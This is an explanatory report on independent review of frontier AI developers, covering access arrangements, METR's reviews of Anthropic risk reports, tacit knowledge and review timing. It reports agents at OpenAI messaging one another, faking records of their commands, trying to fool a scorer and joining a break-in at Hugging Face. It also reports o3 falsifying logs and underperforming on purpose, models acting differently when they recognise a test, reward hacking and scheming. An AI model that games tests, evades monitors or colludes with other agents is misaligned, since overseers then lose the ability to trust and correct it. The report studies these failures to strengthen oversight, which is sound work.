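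Casper and colleagues argue that developers can reduce the risk of leaks from outside reviewers to about the level they already accept with their own employees. They add that employees may pose more risk in one respect, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. Financial auditors, who also see confidential records, work under nondisclosure clauses, contract terms specific to each client and rules against conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each reviewer needs, and logs of every file opened.

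A reviewer could also analyze a model's internals remotely, through a specially designed interface that returns only the results, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In a variant, the reviewer gets full access to a mock model, develops tests on it and submits them for the developer to run on the real model.

Such an interface is hard to design safely because harmless-looking results can leak a lot of information. Sharing a small subset of weights probably poses little risk, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. Another option is secure enclaves, protected computing environments that keep data private during processing, but these still require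 all parties to be online at once and need to handle large computations more efficiently. For the most sensitive material, reviewers can work at the developer's premises.

Charnock and colleagues combine these ideas in a proposal for three levels of access, each lasting at least 20 business days. Level 1 provides black-box access, including the chain of thought and versions without safety training, and suits minor updates or low-risk models. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and detailed descriptions of internal tests, and is for models with significant jumps in ability. Level 3 adds white-box access and full internal reports, and is for cases where the release decision depends on the results. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide level 2 access today. By this standard, the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that lasted less than a week were too short even for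 level 1.

### Reviewing the company's written argument

Outsiders can also review a company's reasoning about risk. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three documents in which Anthropic argued that a risk from its models was very low. METR rated the main claims on whether Anthropic had presented its information clearly, whether the reasoning held up and whether METR agreed.

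METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would, on its own initiative, contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the internal team's criticism of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out dangerous autonomy.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. For example, METR asked whether the company had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured abilities, and whether METR knew about every tool or setting that would make the model more capable. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

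Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not check some of Anthropic's other answers, including its estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three between an earlier draft and the final version, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the model might reason in misaligned ways without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests.

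The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), took three weeks in February and March. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, judged the removals reasonable, and asked more than two dozen questions about the report. Apart from its doubts about the alignment tests, its main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the company could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

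Anthropic's private answers could also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing a model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's abilities. This eased METR's worry about that result but made METR suspect that other experiments contained uncaught errors. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

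The same survey was central to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so it relied primarily on its staff's judgment. METR reviewed the survey questions, internal monitoring results and an internal critique, and found that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

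The lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "<50%". Sixteen people could all have picked that answer while believing the chance was 40%. Anthropic wrote in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule out a higher risk level, and in one table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". It also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it saw only Anthropic's summaries of them.

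METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Its own testing persuaded it, along with the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. Evidence from public use is available only after release, so for a model that only the company's staff use, a reviewer would have to rely on the company's evidence or ask for much more of it.

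### What reviewers take on trust

Reviewers like METR can establish whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence, whether its public summary matches the documents behind it and whether the redactions hide anything important. They can also prompt a company to correct itself, as with the chain of thought. But the company supplies most of the documents and answers the questions, so a reviewer has no direct way to tell whether it has left out an embarrassing test or misreported a figure. After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR's reviews also depend on Anthropic not vetoing them, until METR can restrict Anthropic's control to redactions.

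Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The auditors would choose their own criteria instead of just checking tests that the company had selected. They would examine the whole organization, including its security and its internal use of models. Each finding would lapse when its assumptions no longer held.

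Every audit would also state one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much the auditors had to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, which would mean auditors see more non-public information, rely less on company statements and examine the organization more broadly. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically and organizationally feasible and call for research and pilots to make them so. They also want auditors to see company records, including those showing how computing power is allocated, which could have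 helped METR check the estimates it had to accept in 2025.

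## Knowledge that is not written down

If a developer opened all its files to a reviewer, the reviewer would still lack much of what the company's engineers know, such as which test results to distrust or how to get the best work out of a model. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this know-how tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but could not explain how. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and pass on without meeting. Tacit knowledge usually passes between people who work together, and it can die out if nobody practices it.

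### What laboratories could not learn from papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique came from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

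Some authors deliberately held details back, but the builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the work impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better contact between laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

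Visits had limits too, because hosts would answer questions but volunteer nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask could leave without a crucial detail. The laboratory most willing to help was the one furthest ahead, which had the least to fear from its rivals. An AI developer hosting a reviewer who may publish criticism has more reason to be guarded.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a case closer to AI evaluation, because the task was to measure something. A Moscow group had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly, giving them a high quality factor, or Q. The group reported values up to 400 million, but for about 20 years nobody elsewhere got much above 50 million. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He returned in the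 summer of 1999, and after another week the team measured a Q above 100 million. By watching him, the Glasgow physicists had learned to hang the crystal on a much shorter thread, to judge how much grease the thread needed, and to keep varying the set-up for days after the readings seemed to have settled.

Mistakes in this experiment nearly always made the result too low, because a poor set-up lets energy leak away. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have a similar bias. An evaluator who handles a model badly will usually see it fail at things it can do, and may report that it is safer than it is.

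Collins lists reasons why personal contact helps. An expert may conceal something, or may not realize that a detail needs explaining, while the learner doesn't know to ask about it. Some things are easier to show than to describe, and experts have useful habits that neither side notices. A contractual right to more documents can help against concealment, but it does much less when nobody knows which document to request or the information was never written down.

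MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found similar limits in nuclear weapons design, where documentation was extensive. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook and given up. New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good ones. Even with computer models of up to a million lines of code, designers still needed judgment to know which parts of a model to trust. MacKenzie and Spinardi also recount, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Soviet scientists trying to copy the first American bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original project, even with a detailed description of it.

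MacKenzie concedes that this evidence is not conclusive. Some of the testimony came from opponents of a nuclear test ban, who had an interest in stressing that experience was irreplaceable. The Soviet program also had to create an entire industry, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Most later nuclear states had little contact with earlier teams, yet their first tests all seem to have worked.

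### What an AI developer's staff know

Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments counts as tacit knowledge how engineers approach security problems, improve the performance of AI agents and understand weaknesses in existing systems. For a reviewer, knowing how to draw out a model's full ability may matter most. An agent's score depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding software, and people who have worked with it for months know which combinations work. METR's 2025 checklist for Anthropic asked whether METR knew of every tool or setting that would make the model more capable. An employee could answer honestly but forget to mention a technique they use out of habit.

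Staff may also know which internal figures are misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but its monitors for models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company has since widened its monitoring requirements. At Anthropic, automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer who saw only the test scores would have had little reason to question them.

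Monitoring and permissions can also work differently in practice than on paper. A policy may limit agents to the access they need, but their actual access may depend on who approves exceptions and whether anyone later withdraws them. The engineers who run the system are the most likely to know these details.

Staff also have worries they never put in a report. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking alignment researchers whether they expect current techniques to remain reliable for the next three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready in time. A researcher could have a firm opinion about this but never have had a reason to write it down.

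### Systems, people and documents

According to Charnock and colleagues, a reviewer inside a company can gather evidence by using its internal systems, talking to its staff and reading its documents.

A reviewer who can use the developer's systems can test what a safeguard does, including how its parts work together. A monitor may score well when tested alone even though the software that decides what to send it leaves something out. Charnock and colleagues report that some weaknesses METR found at Anthropic would have been far from obvious without specific knowledge of that company's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its systems for outsiders to test, but outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and the original keeps changing. Mock attacks on live systems can trigger false alarms or disrupt colleagues' work, though developers can reduce the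 confusion by labeling the evaluator's traffic.

Reviewers can learn the reasons behind a system, and practices that were never documented, by interviewing staff. They can also ask for step-by-step demonstrations, read internal messages and attend meetings where staff decide about incidents or releases, then compare what happens with the written procedure. METR's early 2026 questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI produced information that was not in public documents. In an interview for the same project, an Anthropic employee described tightening the training environments as the company's main defense against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. From that description, a reviewer can see where a failure would matter most.

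Documents let reviewers check what people remember and claim. Incident logs show how a safeguard performed over months, while an evaluator's test covers only a few days. Test records may reveal that a reassuring catch rate was measured against weak attacks. Documents also help reviewers choose which systems to probe and whom to interview. But lawyers and other staff may have to screen them for personal data and unrelated material. A court may also be able to order the disclosure of records that a company has shared. For example, a US federal court made Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

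Reviewers can check engineers' accounts, logs and live tests against one another. An engineer may describe a rule that doesn't match the logs, or a live test may fail in a way that only the engineer can explain.

### What it costs to have a reviewer in the room

According to Charnock and colleagues, employees may censor themselves around an evaluator or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluator cannot see. Fear, pressure from the organization and legal concerns can make them hold back, and the dismissals at OpenAI gave safety staff a recent reason for caution. But some employees will tell an evaluator things in informal conversation that they would never put in a form, including concerns they have not raised with management.

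A company that knows when reviewers are coming can also tidy its documents and prepare its staff. Food and drug inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced, but an AI developer needs time to vet visitors, issue laptops and arrange supervision. If an evaluator stays for months, the company has no new visits to prepare for, and employees probably cannot keep up a performance that long, but the evaluator may befriend them and become less impartial.

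Trade secrets are harder to protect when they are in someone's memory rather than in files. Company laptops, supervised rooms and a lawyer's check of the evaluator's notes can stop files from leaving, but they cannot stop an evaluator who has watched engineers improve an agent from using the same approach elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues propose seating evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. These measures probably protect tacit knowledge better than a ban on copying does.

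What an evaluator learns in a three-week review also soon goes out of date, because developers keep introducing new models, tools and monitoring arrangements. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues favor continuous assessment, which would let evaluators build up knowledge of one developer's systems instead of relearning them on each visit.

It would also require more people, and few are qualified. Charnock and colleagues say that judging whether alignment techniques will work on more capable models takes about as much expertise as a senior alignment researcher has. They think too few people are qualified to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, and would rather have evaluators disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. Evaluation organizations that send staff inside companies may have to take them away from research and pre-release tests. Growing demand should eventually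 attract more people. Embedding may help train them if evaluators, like the Glasgow physicists, learn best next to someone who already has the skill.

### Whether documents or automated analysis could replace presence

Better documentation can make some tacit knowledge explicit. Collins mentions a later article on the TEA laser that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to build the laser from it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. In his sapphire paper, Collins suggests that scientists report how long a measurement first took, how many attempts it needed and how many it still needs. AI developers could easily do the same for capability tests, which would help reviewers judge whether a model's failure meant anything.

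There is also evidence that newcomers can get far without personal instruction. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret exercise at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which chose three physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified material, which they did. But they only had to design the bomb on paper, and much of the tacit knowledge in MacKenzie's account comes in when people turn a design into a working object. The know-how AI reviewers need falls somewhere between the two. They judge the developer's claims about a model rather than build one, so they need less know-how than its makers, but they need more of it when they have to interpret a negative result or decide what the developer forgot to test.

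Automated analysis can cover more material than people can read. In the OpenAI investigation, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, analyzed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They delegated much of this to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in usage fees, though Charnock and colleagues describe the agents as often unreliable. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, which no team of human readers could have done. As models improve, this work should become cheaper and more accurate, and it may soon replace much of the reading that evaluators now do at a company's offices.

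However, even a perfect reader can work only from the records. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the OpenAI transcripts because computing environments had reset or runs had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model used as a grader may be fooled, or may help the model it is grading hide misalignment. A reviewer who relies on the developer's own models to read the records takes on that risk.

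The evaluators at OpenAI had to ask staff how the company had put its datasets together, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. They could have asked from their own offices, and some of the laboratories Collins studied learned what they needed by telephone. But Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators on site can also compare the answers with what they see.

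## When review happens during training, internal use and release

Even a well-placed reviewer with good access can start too late, because a developer makes its decisions about a model over many months and has made most of them by the time it announces a release.

### What is still open at each stage

Before training starts, there is no model to test, but a reviewer can read the company's forecast of the model's abilities, check how securely the company would store it, and look at the tasks planned for reinforcement learning. The company can still change any decision, including whether to train the model at all. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR recommended starting this early. It argued that developers should forecast abilities and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, though, and early checks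 miss things. Anthropic reviews its training tasks in advance for any that might reward power-seeking, which means gathering resources or influence as a step towards some later goal. Charnock and colleagues note that the company has not measured how well these checks work, and that some bad tasks got through.

Pretraining produces model weights that are worth stealing. Withdrawing a released model or telling staff to stop using one ends the risk from that use, but METR points out that stopping a training run does not reduce the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. A reviewer at this stage can check how the company protects the weights and compare a checkpoint's general abilities with those of earlier models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing whenever a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training. The company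 can still change the data, stop the run or improve its security before going further.

During reinforcement learning, a badly designed task may reward cheating. The developer can repair the task and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, discarding the training done since. Or it can let the run continue and add examples of better behavior. Apollo Research, in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), warns that each such repair may be reasonable while the whole series amounts to another layer of training, aimed at whatever the staff notice. If they add nicer-looking reasoning whenever they see something alarming, the model may end up with reasoning that looks fine and reveals little. Someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell how many of these repairs were made.

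Once a company deploys a model internally, the model works on real systems, and a reviewer can learn which systems its agents reach, whether the monitors cover all of them, and what staff do when an alarm goes off. The company can still restrict or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo what the model has already done, and some of that may be hard to find. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor. In 2025, METR called on developers, at a minimum, to test a model for dangerous abilities before staff start using it widely.

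Shortly before release, a reviewer can examine the model that customers will get, or something close to it. The company can still delay the launch, strengthen the filters or limit who gets access, although it has already spent the training budget and its staff may have relied on the model for weeks. After release, a company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot retrieve weights that it has published.

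Updating a model reopens questions that an earlier review had settled. UK AISI lists changes that should prompt new tests, such as connecting a model to web search, increasing the length of text it can handle or letting customers fine-tune it. The list also includes developments outside the developer, since other researchers may find ways to get new abilities out of a model that has not changed.

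### Why testing the final checkpoint can be too late

Pre-release testing comes from industries such as cars and toys, where the product mainly endangers its buyer. METR argued in 2025 that powerful AI differs because a company can endanger the public just by having a model or using it internally. Someone might steal the model, an employee might misuse it, or it might pursue unintended goals, possibly while still in training. Testing just before release is too late to prevent these harms if they have already happened. METR compared the problem to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security applies long before a product goes on sale.

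By 2026 the argument had shifted from possible events to actual ones. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". In September Apollo said that late tests do not cover the developer's procedures, and that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes their good behavior harder to interpret.

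OpenAI's study of its o3 model provides the best evidence on what reviewers can no longer see. OpenAI examined checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. In tests of alignment, the share of runs in which the model remarked that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stretch, although the training contained no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, so the model wasn't making the remark everywhere. Earlier work had found that such remarks changed how often o3 misbehaved.

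OpenAI also tracked a broader category of reasoning, about how someone might grade or watch the model, and compared a late checkpoint of o3 with the released version. In one test, an agent has to record readings above a permitted limit, and researchers check whether it falsifies the log. Between the checkpoint and the release, the share of runs with this reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. A reviewer with access only to the released model would have seen almost nothing wrong. OpenAI could not tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight.

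Other tests in the same study had the opposite result. When researchers gave the model an impossible programming task, reasoning about grading or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, so a late test would still have revealed it. In a test where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, deliberate underperformance and similar misconduct rose from 1.7% of runs at the late checkpoint to 10.8% in the released model. A reviewer who stopped at that checkpoint would have underestimated the problem.

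A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that reviews during training help catch scheming when a model shows its intentions for a while and then stops. In its account, a scheming model can pass a final test only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning has become too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. The final test should be enough if either condition fails, and earlier checks won't help if both hold from the start of training. Apollo is "very uncertain" how often a model would show its intentions and then stop, but considers this likely enough to prepare for.

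Apollo proposes three kinds of review, each needing different access. In the simplest, the evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints or sends tests for the developer to run. In the second, the evaluator inspects the training data and tasks. This inspection might cover only the portion between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently, or only an old run whose secrets are now less valuable. In the third, the developer logs the problems its staff saw during training and the changes they made in response. All three can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo doubts that developers will volunteer for review just to get free debugging, because they already understand the faults they most want to fix better than any outsider does.

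Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make: training did not reward attempts to subvert the developer's control, strong tests found no tendency towards such attempts, no attempts occurred during internal deployment, and staff would notice the reasoning behind one. A test of the final checkpoint mainly provides evidence about the second claim.

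### What release-stage tests are good for

In the same 2025 post, METR called pre-release tests probably necessary, because they can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. Testing shortly before release suits those dangers because the people who would cause the harm don't have the model yet. It also covers the version they will get, including filters that may not have existed earlier. METR has continued this work, and its list of publications includes summaries of pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026.

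Pre-release tests are also easier to arrange. Charnock and colleagues left them out of their paper on embedded assessment because an evaluator can usually run them through an API. Someone has to approve the release, so a bad result reaches that person while they can still refuse. During training there may be no such decision, and a worrying result from one checkpoint competes for attention with the next day's work. But a launch date puts pressure on the evaluator as well.

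Models' awareness of tests weakens the evidence from this stage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior.

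OpenAI has tried to measure that difference. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' choices in safety tests with similar choices in real use, such as how an agent responds to a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and false descriptions of the test's purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. So a failed safety test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Measuring the gap requires records of real use, which only the developer has before release.

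### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyberattacks deliberately switched off for the test. The research model would not have had a pre-release review, because there was no release.

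On June 26, the day METR published the summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to an internal system that they were also using to leave messages for one another. On July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI's staff investigated, paused some evaluations and dealt with the weakness. On July 6 they switched to a clean copy of the system, which erased the messages, and the next day the company approved a restart.

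Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but by July 8 some were exchanging messages again. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which started on July 11 and wound down the next day as many of the agents' runs ended.

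Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes their goal as stealing the test's solutions. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not built any such check, although the agents spent much of their effort trying to fool it.

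The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An outside reviewer would have been most useful around July 5, while OpenAI was investigating the outage and had not yet approved the restart. That reviewer could have asked whether the agents might find another way to communicate, and whether anyone would notice if they did. But OpenAI's own staff had the same opportunity to ask and went ahead with the restart, so an outside reviewer would have made a better decision more likely but not certain.

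The outside review began afterwards, when Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI on the evening of July 29 for a planned two days. They wrote a first report, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the transcripts were incomplete, so they returned on August 15 and 16 to work with a fuller set. They published their findings on August 26.

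The four extra days allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If OpenAI had kept to the original schedule, the public account would have left out one of the main organizers.

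The investigators could not have answered some questions even with more time. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure between July 13 and 19. The company also excluded its handling of the incident, its planned repairs, and the question, raised by one researcher, of whether training agents to work together had made them so ready to take instructions from one another. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the messages were erased on July 6, and OpenAI told them that nothing critical was missing. They could not question the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away after the incident.

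Locking away a dangerous model is a defensible precaution, but a late review then loses evidence that an earlier one would have had. Once the model was locked away, nobody could rerun it under slightly different conditions to find out what had triggered its behavior.

### How long a review lasts and what starts it

OpenAI's two-day plan and METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March were both fixed-duration reviews. Companies and evaluators like fixed periods because they can budget for them. But they have to choose the length before the evaluators understand the systems, and an evaluator who finds something odd near the end has a reason not to pursue it. Charnock and colleagues describe a flexible alternative that ends once the evaluators have completed an agreed set of tests or can answer each question with an agreed degree of confidence. A maximum length keeps the review from dragging on.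 The company and the evaluators are likely to disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, because the company will usually be ready to stop first.

In a continuous review, the evaluators stay on, so they can watch a repair from the first proposal to the finished system and check months later that it still works. When something goes wrong, they already have a contract, laptops and accounts. Continuous review costs both sides more, but Charnock and colleagues argue that AI is changing quickly enough to justify it already. To keep long-serving evaluators impartial, they suggest that staff of the evaluation organization who do not work at the company periodically check the findings.

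Where that is not possible, the parties have to decide what sets off each review:

| Timing | What starts the review | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer and evaluator agree each time | Easy to arrange, which suits trials of new methods | The developer may agree only when it expects good results |
| Periodic | The calendar | Evaluators can check earlier repairs and compare results over time | The developer can prepare, and problems may arise between visits |
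| Event-triggered | An agreed event, such as a jump in ability or a failed safeguard | Evaluators go where the risk has changed | They depend on the developer to report the event, which may be an accident |
| Unannounced | The evaluator, at any time within an agreed period | Evaluators see ordinary working conditions | The developer has to arrange supervision and access at short notice |

Charnock and colleagues recommend combining periodic reviews of flexible length with extra reviews after important events, as a stopgap until continuous review is practical. Their triggers include giving agents new tools or permissions, changing the monitoring, and letting a model use much more computing power per task. The outage at OpenAI on July 4 would have been a natural trigger, but only if someone had recognized it in time as more than a technical fault.

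Some simple arithmetic shows how much periodic reviews can miss. Suppose each review lasts *r* weeks, a new one starts every *T* weeks, and some faulty condition, such as a disabled monitor, lasts *d* weeks. The condition overlaps with a review if it begins during the *r* weeks of that review. It also overlaps if it begins in the last *d* weeks before the next review, because it will still be going on when the evaluators arrive. Assume that the condition is equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle. The probability that reviewers are present for some of it is then

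P = min(1, (*r* + *d*) / *T*)

With three-week reviews every quarter, *T* is 13. A condition that lasts two weeks overlaps with a review with probability (3 + 2) / 13, or about 38%. The activity that Wijk and colleagues studied lasted about two and a half weeks, from June 26 to July 13, and the same schedule would have overlapped with it 42% of the time. A condition that lasts ten weeks or longer always overlaps with a review. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors for about eleven months, so quarterly reviewers would have been in the building several times during that period, though they would still have had to look at the contractors' platforms to find the problem.

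The formula counts any overlap, however brief, as success. If reviewers need at least a week with the condition to notice it, the chance in the two-week example drops to 3 in 13. If the logs of a two-week condition are kept for another eight weeks, however, *d* is in effect ten, and evaluators who read the logs can catch every case. Keeping logs is therefore an easier alternative to more frequent visits, provided the fault did not also stop the logging, as it did with Anthropic's filters.

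The calculation's weakest assumption is that reviews are timed at random. A company that knows the schedule could begin a risky two-week experiment the day after the evaluators leave, and the probability would then be zero. This could happen without bad faith, since staff may sensibly put off disruptive work until the evaluators have gone. Unannounced reviews make the timing closer to random. Event-triggered reviews can do better than random if the company reports events promptly, but a company that wants to hide an event can fail to report it.

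### What the rules require, and when

None of the main rules in force requires an outsider to be present while a company trains a model or first uses it internally. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to covering those stages. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, but they can make that assessment themselves.

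The European Union's code of practice calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the European market. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires outside evaluators only for tests of models, so a signatory could meet that requirement without letting outsiders see how its staff supervise agents internally.

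In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Some models are also used internally for more than 30 days before release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for more than a month before the company published its system card, so a 30-day window would have opened after they started using it.

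Illinois's SB 315 requires the most outside scrutiny of the company itself. Charnock and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the law makes large developers undergo the yearly compliance audit and publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. An annual auditor depends heavily on records, because an audit with three weeks on site would overlap with a two-week lapse only about one time in ten.

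## How closeness and dependence weaken a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who starts in time and sees every file can still go easy on the company. Capture happens when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of the organization under review. The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman developed the idea in the 1970s, arguing that industries often take over the regulation meant to restrain them. Capture can happen without a bribe, because a reviewer may hope for a job, worry about the next contract, or come to see the company's problems the way its own staff do.

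### How a company can influence its reviewer

A company influences reviewers most directly through their pay and careers, especially if they are its own employees. Some Boeing engineers who made findings for the US aviation regulator have reported pressure from their managers. Outside reviewers aren't on the developer's payroll, but they may own part of the company or hope to work there later. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. They recommend that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any they have.

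Reviewers also need the developer's permission to see anything, even if they take no money. METR, for example, needs Anthropic's consent to see the next Claude model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Charnock and colleagues warn that fear of legal action can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. They suggest a clause in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

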